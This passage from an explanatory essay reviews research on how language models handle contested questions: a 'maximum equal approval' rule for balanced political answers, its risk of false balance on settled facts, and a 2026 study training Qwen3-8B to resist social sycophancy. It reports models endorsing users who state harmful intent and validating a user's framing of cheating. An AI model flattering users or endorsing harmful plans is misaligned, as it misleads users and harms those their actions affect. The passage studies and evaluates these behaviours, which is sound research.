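The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer did so on more than three. Participants approved of it only slightly less than they approved of an answer that took their own side.

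These figures also bear on whether averaging rewards hedging. With two equal and noisy camps, a hedge must be rated above the midpoint between the two one-sided answers to win the pooled vote. That midpoint is about 0.61 for conservatives and 0.62 for liberals, and both groups rated the balanced answer higher. If ratings like these guided people's choices, pooled votes would usually favour balanced answers on questions of value. But the balanced answers reported other people's views, so the result doesn't show whether averaging rewards phrases such as "I'm not sure". Participants also rated answers one at a time instead of comparing them.

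Averages hide some participants' resistance to balanced answers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

### Approval as a check on accuracy

Stray argues that if participants value accuracy, the answer with maximum equal approval is likely to be rigorous, because a side that noticed missing evidence or bad logic would withhold its approval. Stray and colleagues also expect the rule to push models towards factual answers, but they leave this for future research. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) planned to test questions of fact too, but the published study covered only questions of value.

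The argument works best for one-sided omissions. If an answer about the minimum wage left out evidence of job losses, opponents of an increase would probably object. But approval doesn't reveal a mistake that both sides believe, and it can count against a true statement that one side rejects.

Suppose a plain statement that vaccines don't cause autism gets approval from 90% of the people who accept this and 10% of those who don't. An answer that presents the question as open gets 60% from each group. Neither answer is more popular with both groups, so the rule picks the second because its approval is equal across them. It would do so even if the people who reject the statement were a small minority, because it gives both groups equal weight regardless of size.

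People may also find it hard to judge an answer's accuracy separately from whether they like it. In the 2026 study, ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues cite research on news in which ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness seemed to reflect a single attitude. They take this overlap as a sign that they measured something stable, but it also suggests that approval ratings are a weak independent check on facts.

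Much therefore depends on who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people. Stray thinks constant hedging about the shape of the Earth would be tiresome, but that a model should give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat Earth, in the hope that the opposing arguments will prove more convincing. Stray and colleagues suggest a more formal method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently united group above a certain size. With five sides, the threshold would be a fifth of the population, so the belief about vaccines in the earlier example could qualify.

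Stray bases equal approval on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on relativism about the views themselves, and wants people to be persuaded by better arguments. But a rule designed for disputes about values could produce false balance if developers applied it to settled facts.

### Giving affected people a veto

Considering several perspectives can also make a model more willing to reach a verdict. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop models from siding too readily with users who ask for personal advice. The model considers the other people whom the user's actions would affect.

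1. A frozen copy of the model identifies three such people. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, these might be the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner.
2. The model being trained writes ten possible replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then simulates whether the user and each affected person would accept the reply or veto it.
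4. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes, using a variant of DPO.

When users stated an intent to cause harm, the average rate at which four models endorsed them fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. This rate counts only replies that explicitly endorse or criticise the user. For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to prefer neutral replies. The table shows how often each version took an explicit stance.

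| Version of Qwen3-8B | General advice | Statements of harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Trained to be neutral | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained with vetoes | 28.2% | 85.5% |

For Qwen3-8B, the endorsement rate on harmful statements fell from 52.3% to 2.8%. Together with the table's figures, this means explicit endorsements fell from about 8% of all replies to 2%, while explicit criticism rose from about 7% to 83%. The main change was that the model gave a verdict much more often.

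Avoiding a verdict can be a fault. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral version replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. The version trained with vetoes called cheating "a betrayal of trust". In response to harmful statements generally, the neutral version was much more likely to accept users' framing and validate their emotions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that users can take such replies as approval.

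Letting anyone veto an answer did not favour the blandest one here, though that might seem likely. This is partly because the people harmed by an action have reason to veto support for it, while the user may still accept criticism. It may also have helped that the frozen copy sorted replies into endorsement and pushback, with no category for neutral ones. The result shows that considering several perspectives need not produce hedging, but it does not show that a veto would have the same effect on political questions, where any verdict might offend someone.

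The method also reduced contradictory verdicts. In one test, models received each party's account of the same conflict in turn. The share of cases in which they cleared both narrators of blame fell from 62.9% to 26.6%.

But the trained model could be too critical. On Reddit posts about personal conflicts, it more often blamed people whom other users had cleared. On general advice, its endorsement rate fell from 83% after the first round of training to 45% after the third, and the researchers suspect that more training would lower it further. They had adjusted the method on separate questions until the model endorsed users about as often as people do, so the right amount of criticism came from both this tuning and the vetoes.

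The model also sometimes replied as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. This happened in 26.7% of replies to harmful statements, but an extra round of training reduced this to 4.9%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also warn that the simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes, and that the Reddit users whose verdicts served as a benchmark don't represent every culture.
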